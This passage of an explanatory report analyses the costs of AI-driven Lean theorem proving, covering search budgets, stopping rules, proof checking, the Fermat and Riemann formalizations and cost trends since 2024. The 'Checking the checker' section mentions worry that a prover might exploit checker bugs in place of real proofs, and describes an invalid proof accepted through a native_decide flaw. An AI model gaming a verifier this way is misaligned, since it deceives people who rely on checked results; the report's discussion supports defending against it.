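The simple loop resolved more than three times as many conjectures as Nexus at a similar cost per success. Its models were two to three months newer, which may explain part of the difference. The Nexus team also checked by hand that its 44 statements matched the original conjectures, while Adamczewski used the statements as they were. At least one of his results is trivial. The original conjecture says that a sequence matches another one shown in a published figure, but the Lean version, which the model proved for $3, defines the second sequence as a copy of the first.

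These conjectures were probably much easier than the Erdős problems, and few people may ever have tried to prove them. When the Nexus team selected them, it asked Gemini to leave out famous ones, and the encyclopedia lists no links or references for 47% of those selected.

Adamczewski also tested models on a random sample of 100 conjectures with a cap of $200. The number resolved ranged from 29 with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44 with Claude Fable 5. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate loop with subagents and a persistent memory made a difference. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

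With returns like these, a fixed budget produces more proofs if it is spread over more conjectures. A budget of $20,000 could fund searches on 400 conjectures at up to $50 each or on 100 at up to $200 each. At the rates above, the 400 searches would resolve about 120 conjectures with Opus 4.8, and the 100 searches would resolve 44 with the stronger Fable 5. Spreading the budget only helps someone who would be satisfied with a proof of any of the conjectures.

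Companies that announce only their successes give outsiders no way to make such estimates. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had produced new results on ten long-standing problems, in fields ranging from sphere packing to group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result, at the prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, took the figure to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives $2,000 as the total.

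On either reading, the figure leaves out part of the cost of a verified proof. It seems to cover only finding the arguments, since Astra wrote the Lean versions afterwards. OpenAI also calls the ten results a selection, and Willison points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. If Astra had tried 100 problems at $200 each to get these ten results, each result would have cost $2,000. Some of the ten may also have been unusually easy to solve. Experts told Scientific American that two of the proofs used ideas from the recent literature without proper credit, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

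### One long attempt or several

A prover's budget for a theorem can go to one long attempt or several shorter ones, such as one attempt of up to $300 or three of up to $100 each. The better choice depends on how the chance of success per dollar changes during an attempt. If the chance rises as the model collects useful lemmas, one long attempt is cheaper. If it falls because the model gets stuck on a bad idea, fresh starts are cheaper. If it stays constant, both cost the same, although the shorter attempts finish sooner when run in parallel.

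Moalla and colleagues tested this on six of the Erdős problems that Nexus had solved, running h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each. They then worked out what would have happened if they had run the attempts in parallel groups of various sizes and stopped each group at its first proof.

On five of the problems, a single attempt cost $138 on average and succeeded 82.5% of the time. Groups of three cost $202 and succeeded at least as often. Counting failures, the cost per proof was therefore about $167 for single attempts and up to $245 for groups of three. On the sixth problem, number 125, h1 always timed out, though Nexus's agent D had solved it in half of its attempts.

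The Nexus team didn't publish the cost of its failures, so a comparison with Nexus itself has to leave them out. By this narrower measure, on the same five problems, one h1 attempt reached 82.5% for $121. Three attempts by Nexus's agent A reached 75.4% for $191, and one attempt by agent D reached 76% for $317, not counting the cost of AlphaProof.

Leaving out failures can distort a comparison between long and repeated attempts. Moalla and colleagues give an invented example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100 and a 10% chance of spending $100 and failing. The table extends their example to include failures.

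| | One attempt | Two in parallel, stopped at the first proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof | 90% | 99% |
| Cost per success | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| Average cost, failures included | $20.80 | $9.92 |
| All-in cost per proof | $23.11 | $10.02 |

Here the second attempt saves money, because when one search would have gone on to spend $100, the other usually finds a proof quickly and the long search can be stopped. Stopping every attempt at $1 and starting again is even cheaper, at an average of $1.25 per proof. Repeated attempts are good value when many succeed quickly and the rest run for a long time.

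The Erdős problems didn't follow this pattern on average, but results varied by problem. On number 152, groups of ten attempts succeeded 87.5% of the time for $483, a higher rate than smaller groups could reach at that price. Across the five problems, repeated attempts also succeeded more often than single attempts once the budget was large enough.

The evidence for long attempts is limited. It comes from five problems, chosen because h1 and both Nexus agents had each solved them at least once. The model's instructions may matter more than how the budget is divided. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with h1's detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with the same $150 cap on each attempt.

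Moalla and colleagues conclude that the right balance is hard to set in advance and suggest leaving it to the model, which can drop one approach and try another within a single attempt. But models sometimes continue with an approach that isn't working, as in the failed Nexus proofs. A separate program can make the decision instead.

### Predicting whether another attempt will succeed

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, built such a controller for a prover that works through a plan of lemmas. A small general model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes the plan in prose, and another model translates the lemmas into Lean. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove the theorem, assuming the lemmas are true. If it succeeds, it tries to prove each lemma it used. If any step fails, the prover discards the plan and starts a new one.

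Provers of this kind usually make a fixed number of attempts at each lemma before they give up on the plan. The controller decides after every failure, beginning with the second:

1. It estimates the cost of another attempt, c, as the average number of tokens in the attempts so far.
2. It estimates the chance that another attempt will succeed, q, from the number of failures, the similarity between the failed proofs and the variety of Lean's error messages. A prover that keeps running into the same error may be stuck.
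3. It calculates q − λc, where λ (lambda) is a number that sets how heavily cost counts against success.
4. If the result is positive, the prover tries again. If not, it abandons the plan.

The researchers trained the estimate of q on 42 PutnamBench problems and tested the controller on 43 others. The 28.9% saving is an average over a range of budgets. In one comparison, the fixed schedule solved 44.0% of the problems, and the controller solved 43.6% with 28.4% less compute. With the same compute, the controller improved the solve rate by 7.9%.

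Much of the useful information came from the failed proofs themselves. A controller that looked only at the number of failures saved 13.1%. One that knew each target's true chance of success saved 62%, so better predictions could roughly double the benefit. But they would have to be accurate, because adding 5% random noise to the true chances reduced the saving to 28.2%, and 10% noise reduced it to 17%.

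The test was small because it needed a lot of compute, an estimated 1,600 to 2,000 hours on GH200 chips. It also used only problems that a larger Goedel model had already solved. In a collection like the 353 Erdős problems, where nearly every search fails, stopping early could save a larger share of the budget. But the controller would have few successes to learn from, so its estimates of q might be poor.

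### When to stop

The controller's rule follows from a simple calculation. Suppose that a proof is worth V dollars, and that the next step of the search costs c dollars and has a chance q of completing the proof. Taking that step and then stopping gains qV on average and costs c. The step is therefore worth taking if

qV > c, or equivalently c/q < V.

The ratio c/q is the expected cost of one more proof at this point in the search. If a step costs $10 and has a 5% chance of success, proofs cost $200 each on average, so the step is worth taking if a proof is worth $500 but not if it is worth $100. The ETH Zurich rule is the same rule with λ = 1/V, so choosing λ means choosing V, the value of a proof.

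The formula doesn't include money already spent. A search that has used $900 of a $1,000 budget has no more reason to continue than one that has just started, unless the $900 produced useful lemmas. Past failures matter only as evidence about q. In the invented example below, half the theorems are within the prover's reach. Each attempt costs $10 and has a 20% chance of proving a theorem within reach.

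| Failures so far | Chance that the theorem is within reach | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | c/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | $100 |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% | $172 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% | $203 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | $516 |

If a proof is worth $200, the prover should stop after five failures on a theorem, because a sixth attempt would produce proofs at $203 each. With this limit, it will prove about a third of the theorems at an average of $124 per proof, including failures. That average isn't enough to decide whether a sixth attempt is worthwhile, because it covers all the proofs rather than only the additional ones.

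Applying the rule to only the next step can stop a search too early. Suppose a proof is worth $100 and the prover must first spend $10 on a lemma, after which another $10 gives a 30% chance of success. The lemma alone can't finish the proof, so the first step fails the test. But the two steps together cost $20 and return $30 on average, so the prover should take them. The calculation therefore has to cover the whole plan, not just the next step. Checking one step at a time is enough when c/q only rises as the search goes on, as in the table.

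OEIS Open roughly shows what the rule implies for a real set of problems. Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures with a cap of $50. If its success rate rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in the cap, these figures determine c/q for the last dollar spent at any cap.

| Cap per conjecture | Share resolved | c/q for the last dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | about $90 |
| $50 | 30% | about $810 |
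| $200 | 36% | about $2,900 |

A cap of $50 therefore makes sense if a proof is worth about $800, even though the average cost per proof at that cap is at most $127. These figures depend on a trend that Adamczewski calls approximate, and the models were told their budgets, which may have affected how they worked.

When a fixed budget can't cover every theorem, V is hard to state in dollars, but c/q can still be used to decide where to spend next. If all the proofs are equally valuable, the next dollar should go to the theorem with the lowest c/q, whether that means continuing a search, restarting it with a new plan or moving to a theorem that nobody has tried. Someone who needs every theorem in a set has to keep paying for the hardest ones, at a price per proof far above the average.

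## What it costs to check a proof

Most published costs per proof leave out C, the cost of checking. This usually makes little difference, because checking a proof takes far less computing than finding it. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a prover can choose between six tactics at each step. The prover may have to try a great many of the roughly 3.7 quadrillion (6^20) possible sequences, while the checker only has to go through the 20 steps of the finished proof. The time this takes depends on the length of the proof and the computation in each step, not on how hard the proof was to find.

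### Compiling and replaying

Lean checks a proof in two stages. It first compiles the file, running the tactics to build a proof term, which is a complete record of the logical steps. The kernel then checks the term. Replaying a proof means passing a stored term through the kernel again without running the tactics.

Compiling usually takes longer than replaying because many tactics run a small search. `linarith`, for example, looks for a combination of known inequalities that gives a contradiction, but the kernel checks only the combination that worked. If a script tries ten tactics in turn and the tenth closes the goal, Lean runs all ten when it compiles the file, but the term contains only the proof produced by the tenth.

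Some tactics, such as `decide +kernel`, prove a statement by having the kernel evaluate it. To prove that no number below a million has some property, the kernel may have to test a million cases. The proof is one line long, but every replay repeats the whole computation.

### Ordinary proofs

Loading Mathlib can take longer than checking the proof. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that keeping Mathlib loaded saved about 10 seconds per check on average. The Kimina Lean Server, which several research groups use to check their provers' output, also does this. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes how the server keeps a pool of Lean sessions open, divides batches of proofs among them and returns the errors in a structured form.

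*AXLE* (2026), a paper on a similar cloud service, compares that service with Kimina on 5,000 proofs of competition problems. Kimina was marginally faster, and both were about twice as fast as starting a new Lean process for each proof. Once Mathlib was loaded, the median proof compiled in less than a second. By comparison, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would need 68 seconds to write an average DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempt with reasoning.

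*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* reports that Kimina checked 10,000 proofs in an average of 0.164 seconds each on a machine with 72 processor cores and 64 Lean sessions. Even if all 72 cores were busy throughout, each proof used about 12 core-seconds. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, a check costs at most 0.016 cents.

The next table compares this with the cost of writing a proof, using DeepSeek-Prover-V2's average token counts on MiniF2F.

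| Attempt | Output tokens | Cost of writing | Writing cost / checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, at DeepSeek V4 Flash's price | 762 | 0.02 cents | 1.3 |
| With reasoning, at DeepSeek V4 Flash's price | 6,752 | 0.19 cents | 12 |
| With reasoning, at GPT-6.2 Astra's price | 6,752 | 27 cents | about 1,600 |

The cost of checking proofs is negligible compared with the cost of writing them if the model is expensive or reasons at length. If a cheap model writes short proofs without reasoning, checking them can cost almost as much as writing them. Making more attempts doesn't change these ratios, because Lean has to check the failed proofs too.

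### When checking becomes expensive

Checking costs more in a tree search, which calls Lean after every tactic. AlphaProof can run 1.4 million tactics in 12 TPU-hours, which cost $26. If Lean took a tenth of a second per tactic on one core, it would add about $2 to that cost. If it took a full second, it would add about $19. *Learning Lean Feedback* notes that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an earlier DeepSeek model, used thousands of processor cores to run Lean in its tree search. Kimina-Prover Preview used 640 cores to check proofs during training.

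Adding processors helps only up to a point. In the same paper, doubling the number of Lean sessions from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15%, but going to 96 added less than 1%. The researchers' program sends proofs to Lean in batches of 256, and a batch isn't finished until its slowest proof is. A proof that hangs runs for 60 seconds before it times out, and the program retries it once, so one bad proof can hold up a batch for two minutes.

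In reinforcement learning, expensive GPUs may sit idle while proofs are checked. The paper's learned evaluator presumably saved much of its GPU time by avoiding that wait.

A timeout also doesn't show whether the proof is correct. The proof may be correct but slow to check, or it may contain a step that would never finish. All sixteen attempts by Moalla and colleagues to solve Erdős problem 125 with h1 timed out, even though AlphaProof Nexus had shown that a proof Lean can check exists. In such a case, generating more tokens may not help unless the model finds an argument that is easier to check. The harness could allow Lean more time, but then every proof that hangs would use more compute.

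### The Fermat proof

In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude could follow the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, but it had to spell out every step and build much of the theory that Mathlib lacked. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

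Anthropic's account doesn't give a cost for this. At Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $240,000. If output made up 34% of the bill, as it did for h1 with Gemini 3 Flash, the total would be about $700,000. Several earlier attempts failed, and they would probably add to that total.

The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the statement and proof of each theorem in separate files. Lean compiled each proof against only the statements it relied on, so agents could work in parallel without waiting for one another's proofs. This reduced the compute needed for checking during the search, but Lean had not yet checked the whole proof together.

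Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team checked the proof. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project. It also ran comparator, a tool that checks the statement and replays the proof, and nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel written in Rust.

In an assessment that Anthropic quotes, Claude puts a clean build of the project at 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. That is 563 core-hours, or about $28 at the assumed price. The output tokens cost about 8,500 times as much, but the agents' work took only about 45 times as long as the build because so many of them worked at once.

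The proof is also longer than it needs to be. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files are verbatim copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. About 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, some of them 2,000 times the default. Rewriting the proof could greatly reduce the compute needed to compile it, but would itself take tokens or human labour.

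The proof also has to be recompiled when Lean is updated, and some files need repair first. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Anyone who wants to build on the proof with current versions of Lean will have to keep making such repairs.

### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and the proof runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

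The cost of finding the proof doesn't appear to be public. Claude used about 460 output tokens per line in the Fermat project. At that rate, 17 million lines would take nearly 8 billion tokens and cost a little over $300,000. The actual cost may well be higher, because this time Claude and Alpöge also had to discover the mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

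Checking the proof took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative said they had full confidence in it. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists Lean's official kernel and several independent ones among the checkers used.

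The most detailed timings come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports that he compiled every file and exported the complete proof to a single 62-gigabyte file. He then ran other kernels on it, including nanoda and con-leche, a new checker. The table compares their times with the Fermat build and counts each thread as one core, which probably overstates the compute used.

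| Task | Time and processors | Core-hours | Cost at 5 cents per core-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Fermat proof | 5 h 52 min on 96 cores | 563 | $28 |
| Replaying the Riemann proof in nanoda | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 37 | $1.85 |
| Replaying the Riemann proof in con-leche | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 3.5 | $0.17 |

If the Riemann proof took as many core-hours per line to compile as the Fermat proof, compiling it would take about 740 core-hours, 20 times what nanoda needed to replay it. This estimate is rough because the two proofs may differ a good deal in how much computing their tactics need.

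Other people can check the proof from the exported file without compiling it. They need about 50 gigabytes of memory for con-leche, or roughly 100 for the full set of checks. They don't have to trust Sutherland's compilation, because the kernel checks every step in the file. The export also contains no executable code, so a malicious program hidden in the source files couldn't interfere with the check.

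Checking time also depends on the number of processors used. Lean's official kernel checks the exported file on a single thread, and it was still running when Sutherland updated his page that evening, hours after nanoda had finished. He had already used another Lean tool to replay the compiled files one module at a time, which finished within about an hour and a half of the end of compilation.

Another independent kernel, lean4lean, stopped at its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules. All five contained computations that used `decide +kernel`, and lean4lean accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. If he had treated reaching the limit as a rejection, he would have wrongly reported a gap in the proof.

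### Checking the checker

A kernel is itself a program and may contain bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of Lean's kernel exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Using a second kernel means replaying the proof again, and a replay cost less than $2 for the Riemann proof.

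This precaution became more important in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a prover might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked, but he wrote con-leche because he wanted a checker that could not accept a false statement.

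His first design justified each step of a check in a separate logical system based on set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. con-leche comes with a formal proof that it never accepts an incorrect proof, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. On the Riemann proof, it used about a tenth of the processor time that nanoda did. The greater assurance therefore added no processor time to the check, though somebody first had to verify the checker.

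Errors can also come from outside the kernel. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a function that extracts part of a text. Given a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returns nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Because `native_decide` trusts compiled code, Lean could prove two contradictory statements, from which any statement follows.

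A single command exposed the trick by listing the proof's axioms, which included an extra one added by `native_decide`. The kernel wasn't at fault. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version of Lean, but his list contained only the three standard axioms, so that proof can't have used this trick. The command takes almost no compute, but someone has to run it and read the result.

Comparator, like SafeVerify, guards against altered statements and extra axioms. According to a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, it first rebuilds the original statement and the solution in an isolated environment and exports both. Rebuilding takes most of the compute, since comparing the statements takes little. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Rute warned that such tools sometimes reject a proof over a trivial difference in syntax. A person may then have to investigate,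 or the prover may use more tokens on a proof that was already correct.

### Reviewing the statement

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove exactly the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Computers can do most of the checking for the last three questions, but the first depends on what people meant by the theorem.

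For the Riemann hypothesis, the first question was easy to answer. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition that Alpöge hadn't written. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reviewer needs to know why the definition excludes those values and check that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Many mathematicians can do this much faster than they could read even a small part of the proof.

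The length of a proof doesn't add to this work. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, and Claude wrote the others. Nobody has to review Claude's statements to trust the result, because the kernel would not accept a proof of a false one. A false intermediate statement can still waste tokens, so the agents usually reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. Once, before anyone had spent money on a proof, an agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that another agent had only reasoned about.

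Formal statements of open conjectures need more careful review because they are newer and fewer people have used them. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open in the Formal Conjectures collection. It settled eight and also disproved several statements that turned out to be wrongly formalised, including the Poincaré variant. The disproofs were short, and the collection's maintainers have since corrected most of those statements.

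Cheap search therefore mainly helps people find mistakes that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. A prover may find a counterexample if a missing hypothesis makes a conjecture false. But if an extra hypothesis makes the conjecture weaker and it is still difficult, the search may cost hundreds of dollars and produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and Lean's output won't reveal the mistake. The OEIS conjecture that became trivial when formalised was easier to spot because a $3 proof looks suspicious, but someone still had to compare the formal statement with the original.

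The cost of this review depends on the number and difficulty of the statements, so it doesn't fall when search gets cheaper. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour per statement, review adds $50 to the cost of each proof. That is a third of the total when the search costs $100 and 98% when it costs $1. Cheaper search also encourages people to try more conjectures, which leaves more statements to review.

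A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post about formal proof, makes a similar argument about software, where the hard part is determining whether the specification is right. The commenter adds that when proofs take little effort, statements are easier to revise, because people can quickly see what follows from each version. AlphaProof Nexus similarly tested the OEIS definitions against their known opening terms, but the team still had to do a review by hand.

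## How the cost per proof has changed since 2024

Published costs per proof have fallen since 2024, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten within a year, but the rate depends heavily on the results compared. A fair comparison needs results from two dates that cover the same problems, solve the same number of them and measure cost the same way. Few published results allow this, because most developers report one score and one cost, and they measure cost in different ways.

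Aleph Prover shows why the number of problems solved matters. The company Logical Intelligence fine-tuned it to prove properties of code, but also ran it on PutnamBench several times. Each new run had a higher cost cap and covered only the problems that Aleph had not yet solved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) gives an average of about $23 per solved problem for the first run, and later versions of the page give the figures for later runs. The last column of the table shows each increase in total cost divided by the number of additional problems solved.

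| Date | Solved | New cap per problem | Average per solved problem | Cost of each added problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 500 of 660 | $100 | $23 | $23 |
| December 2025 | 637 of 672 | $300 | $54 | about $170 |
| January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $1,000 | $68 | $349 |
| August 2026 | 672 of 672 | a further $500 | $74 | about $1,080 |

Aleph's average cost per proof tripled in nine months because the later problems were harder.

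In its later reports, Logical Intelligence adds the cost of failed attempts on a problem to the average only once Aleph has solved that problem, so the $23 probably leaves out the first run's failures. If each of the 160 failures used up its $100, the cost per proof in November 2025, including failures, was about $55.

A system's reported score and cost can also come from different runs. Comparisons list Hilbert, the earlier system that splits goals into smaller ones, at 70% on PutnamBench and about $244 per problem. Moalla and colleagues point out that Hilbert's developers did not track the compute for the 70% run. The $244 is another team's estimate, based on a smaller run that solved 55.9%, so it isn't the cost of the 70% result.

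*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, argues that an evaluation should record the exact statement, the model, the tools, the resources used and any human help. With such records, outsiders could compare costs fairly over time. For now, they have only a few imperfect pairs of results to compare.

### The closest comparisons

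The development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66 of the 100 settled statements in Formal Conjectures, a fixed set released in May 2026, with a cap of $100 per problem. At the end of October, Moalla and colleagues reported that their simple loop, h1, had proved the same number with a cap of $25 using Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of less than $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol.

All three figures are caps, so average spending was lower in each case. The comparison still favours h1, because its developers recorded the cost of each proof and could find the lowest cap at which h1 reached 66. For Nexus, only the upper limit is public. If Nexus had found all its proofs within the first $40, a $40 cap would have given the same score.

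Another pair concerns problem A5 from the 2025 Putnam competition. It asks which pattern of rises and falls the largest number of orderings of 1, 2, …, n follow, and the hard part is to prove that the alternating pattern wins. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, describe how their system solved it in January 2026. Numina-Lean-Agent runs Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and adds four kinds of tool:

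- an interface to Lean that reports goals and errors;
- a search engine for existing theorems;
- an informal prover, in which one copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in prose and another checks it three times, for up to 20 rounds;
- a discussion partner, which lets Claude ask other models for ideas.

The system solved four of the twelve problems without the informal prover and all but A5 with it. Claude repeatedly got stuck on A5's main lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the context had grown too long, so they gave the lemma to a separate subagent, which got a hint from GPT-5.2 and then wrote the Lean proof. This took 34 hours. They usually budgeted about $50 per problem, but allowed about $1,000 for A5 and $300 for B6.

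h1 later solved A5 from the same formal statement for $81.52, in one run with GPT-5.2 alone. That looks like a twelvefold fall, but it compares a budget with actual spending. Liu and colleagues say that their budgets indicate relative effort and aren't exact accounts. A5 is also the most flattering problem to choose. Numina's budgets for all twelve problems add up to $1,800, and h1 spent $565 on them, a difference of about three times. Better models don't explain the gap either, since Liu and colleagues already had GPT-5.2 in January.

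Both sides of the full PutnamBench comparison are spending figures. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports $49,713.80 for all 672 problems, or $73.98 each. With GPT-5.5, h1 reached the same score at an estimated $17.86 per problem. Two details make the gap uncertain:

- Aleph's developers corrected 28 faulty statements, and their total leaves out whatever Aleph had spent on those problems before the corrections.
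- h1's figure counts the extra attempts at the last two problems only up to the point where the cheapest successful one finished. Counting everything those attempts actually spent raises the average to $20.99.

The August date of Aleph's result is also misleading, because most of the money went on runs from 2025 and the first days of 2026. By 6 January 2026, Aleph had solved 668 problems for $45,377.66, which was 91% of the final cost.

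In June 2026, Goedel-Architect solved 508 PutnamBench problems at an average of $0.21 per solved problem. Six months earlier, Aleph's first run had solved 500 at an average of $23. Both averages appear to leave out the cost of failures. A rough estimate that includes it gives $0.58 and $55. Either way, the cost per solved problem fell by a factor of about 100. Goedel-Architect's proofs came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the cheapest models on the market.

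The three pairs that meet the conditions most closely compare Goedel-Architect in the summer of 2026 with h1 in October, and the changes are much smaller. h1's average cost per PutnamBench problem tried was almost the same as Goedel-Architect's at 508 problems solved, about a quarter lower at 597 or 598, and slightly higher at 642. Each pair uses the same or similar models, and the results are only a few months apart, so a large fall would have been surprising.

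### The 2024 and 2026 olympiads

The longest comparison covers two years. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof used test-time reinforcement learning, which took hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At about $52 per TPU-day, 200 to 500 TPU-days would cost roughly $10,000 to $26,000. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six of the 2026 problems in a single run each, at an average cost of about $8 per problem. Because no run failed, all the usual cost measures give the same result.

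The cost per problem therefore fell by a factor of between 1,250 and 3,250, but the two olympiads had different problems. In 2024, AlphaProof also didn't attempt the geometry problem, which went to AlphaGeometry 2, and two of the six problems remained unsolved. Whatever Google DeepMind spent on those two should count towards the cost of the proofs it found, which would make the fall larger.

Other differences make the fall look too large. Google DeepMind was trying to solve as many problems as possible and had little reason to look for the smallest sufficient budget. AlphaProof's compute ladder shows that it could prove many older olympiad problems for a few cents each. The huge fall applies to problems at the limit of what the 2024 system could do, and is little evidence of how the cost of routine proofs has changed.

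### Halving times

If the cost falls at a steady rate, the time it takes to halve is

t = months × ln 2 / ln(old cost / new cost).

For A5, the cost fell by a factor of 12.3 in the 9.3 months between the two publications, so the halving time is 9.3 × 0.693 / 2.51, or 2.6 months. The table shows the results of the same formula for the other pairs, using the months between publications or, for the olympiads, between competitions.

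| Comparison | Old cost | New cost | Months | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures, 66 proved (caps) | $100 | under $9 | 5.8 | under 1.7 months |
| Putnam 2025, A5 (budget against spending) | $1,000 | $81.52 | 9.3 | 2.6 months |
| Putnam 2025, all twelve (budget against spending) | $1,800 | $565 | 9.3 | 5.6 months |
| PutnamBench, all 672 | $73.98 | $17.86 | 2.2 | 1.1 months |
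| The same, dated from January 2026 | $73.98 | $17.86 | 9.8 | 4.8 months |
| PutnamBench, about 500 (cost per success) | $23 | $0.21 | 6.2 | 0.9 months |
| PutnamBench, 597 or 598 | $1.47 | $1.08 | 4.8 | 11 months |
| PutnamBench, 642 | $5.80 | $6.32 | 3.9 | none, since the cost rose |
| Olympiad problems, 2024 and 2026 | $10,000–26,000 | $8 | 24 | 2.1–2.3 months |

The estimates range from a halving time of less than a month to no decline. Moving one date by seven and a half months changes the halving time for the full PutnamBench from 1.1 months to 4.8. The olympiad estimate is less sensitive to errors in the old cost because the formula uses a logarithm. If AlphaProof's chips were worth only a fifth as much, the halving time would still be between 2.5 and 3 months. However, this doesn't correct for the fact that the old and new costs are for different problems.

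Selective reporting probably makes the decline look faster than it is. Developers have little reason to publish a comparison unless their system is cheaper. They also choose which older result to compare with, and a more expensive one makes the drop look larger. A5 became a well-known example because it cost far more than the other problems. The pairs for 508 and 642 problems are public only because Moalla and colleagues report whole curves of cost against score, including the points where h1 has no advantage.

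Extrapolating this trend soon gives implausibly low costs. If the cost of an olympiad problem kept halving every 2.1 months, it would be about 0.3 cents by July 2028, enough for about 10,000 output tokens at the reference price for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Writing out a 924-line proof, the average length of Aleph's proofs on PutnamBench, could use all of those tokens. The trend could therefore continue only if tokens became far cheaper or proofs far shorter.

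### Cheaper tokens

The cost of a proof can fall because tokens get cheaper, the model needs fewer of them, or the harness wastes fewer of them. Comparisons that change only one of these factors help separate their effects.

A price cut lowers the cost per proof even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens when it came out in July 2026. OpenAI later listed it at $4 and $20. At those prices, the tokens h1 used per olympiad problem would cost between $5.40 and $6.50 instead of about $8, depending on the share of output tokens.

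The leading models' prices haven't fallen steadily, however. Moalla and colleagues list prices of $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, $15 for GPT-5.4 and $30 for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra started at $50, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $40. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Cheaper tokens explain much of the decline in cost per proof only where a small or open model has become good enough to replace an expensive one, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did for the easier three-quarters of PutnamBench.

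### Stronger models and better harnesses

The next table shows what happens when researchers change the model but keep the harness.

| Problems | Harness | Older or weaker model | Newer or stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 olympiad, all six | h1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $54.37 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $8.07 |
| Formal Conjectures, 66 proved | h1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 cap | GPT-5.6 Sol, under $9 cap |
| Putnam 2025, twelve problems | h1 | Claude Opus 4.7, $25.97 (11 solved) | Claude Opus 4.8, $7.87 (12 solved) |
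| PutnamBench | Humanfia | GPT-5.5, $44.60 (670 solved) | GPT-5.6 Sol, $44.50 (672 solved) |

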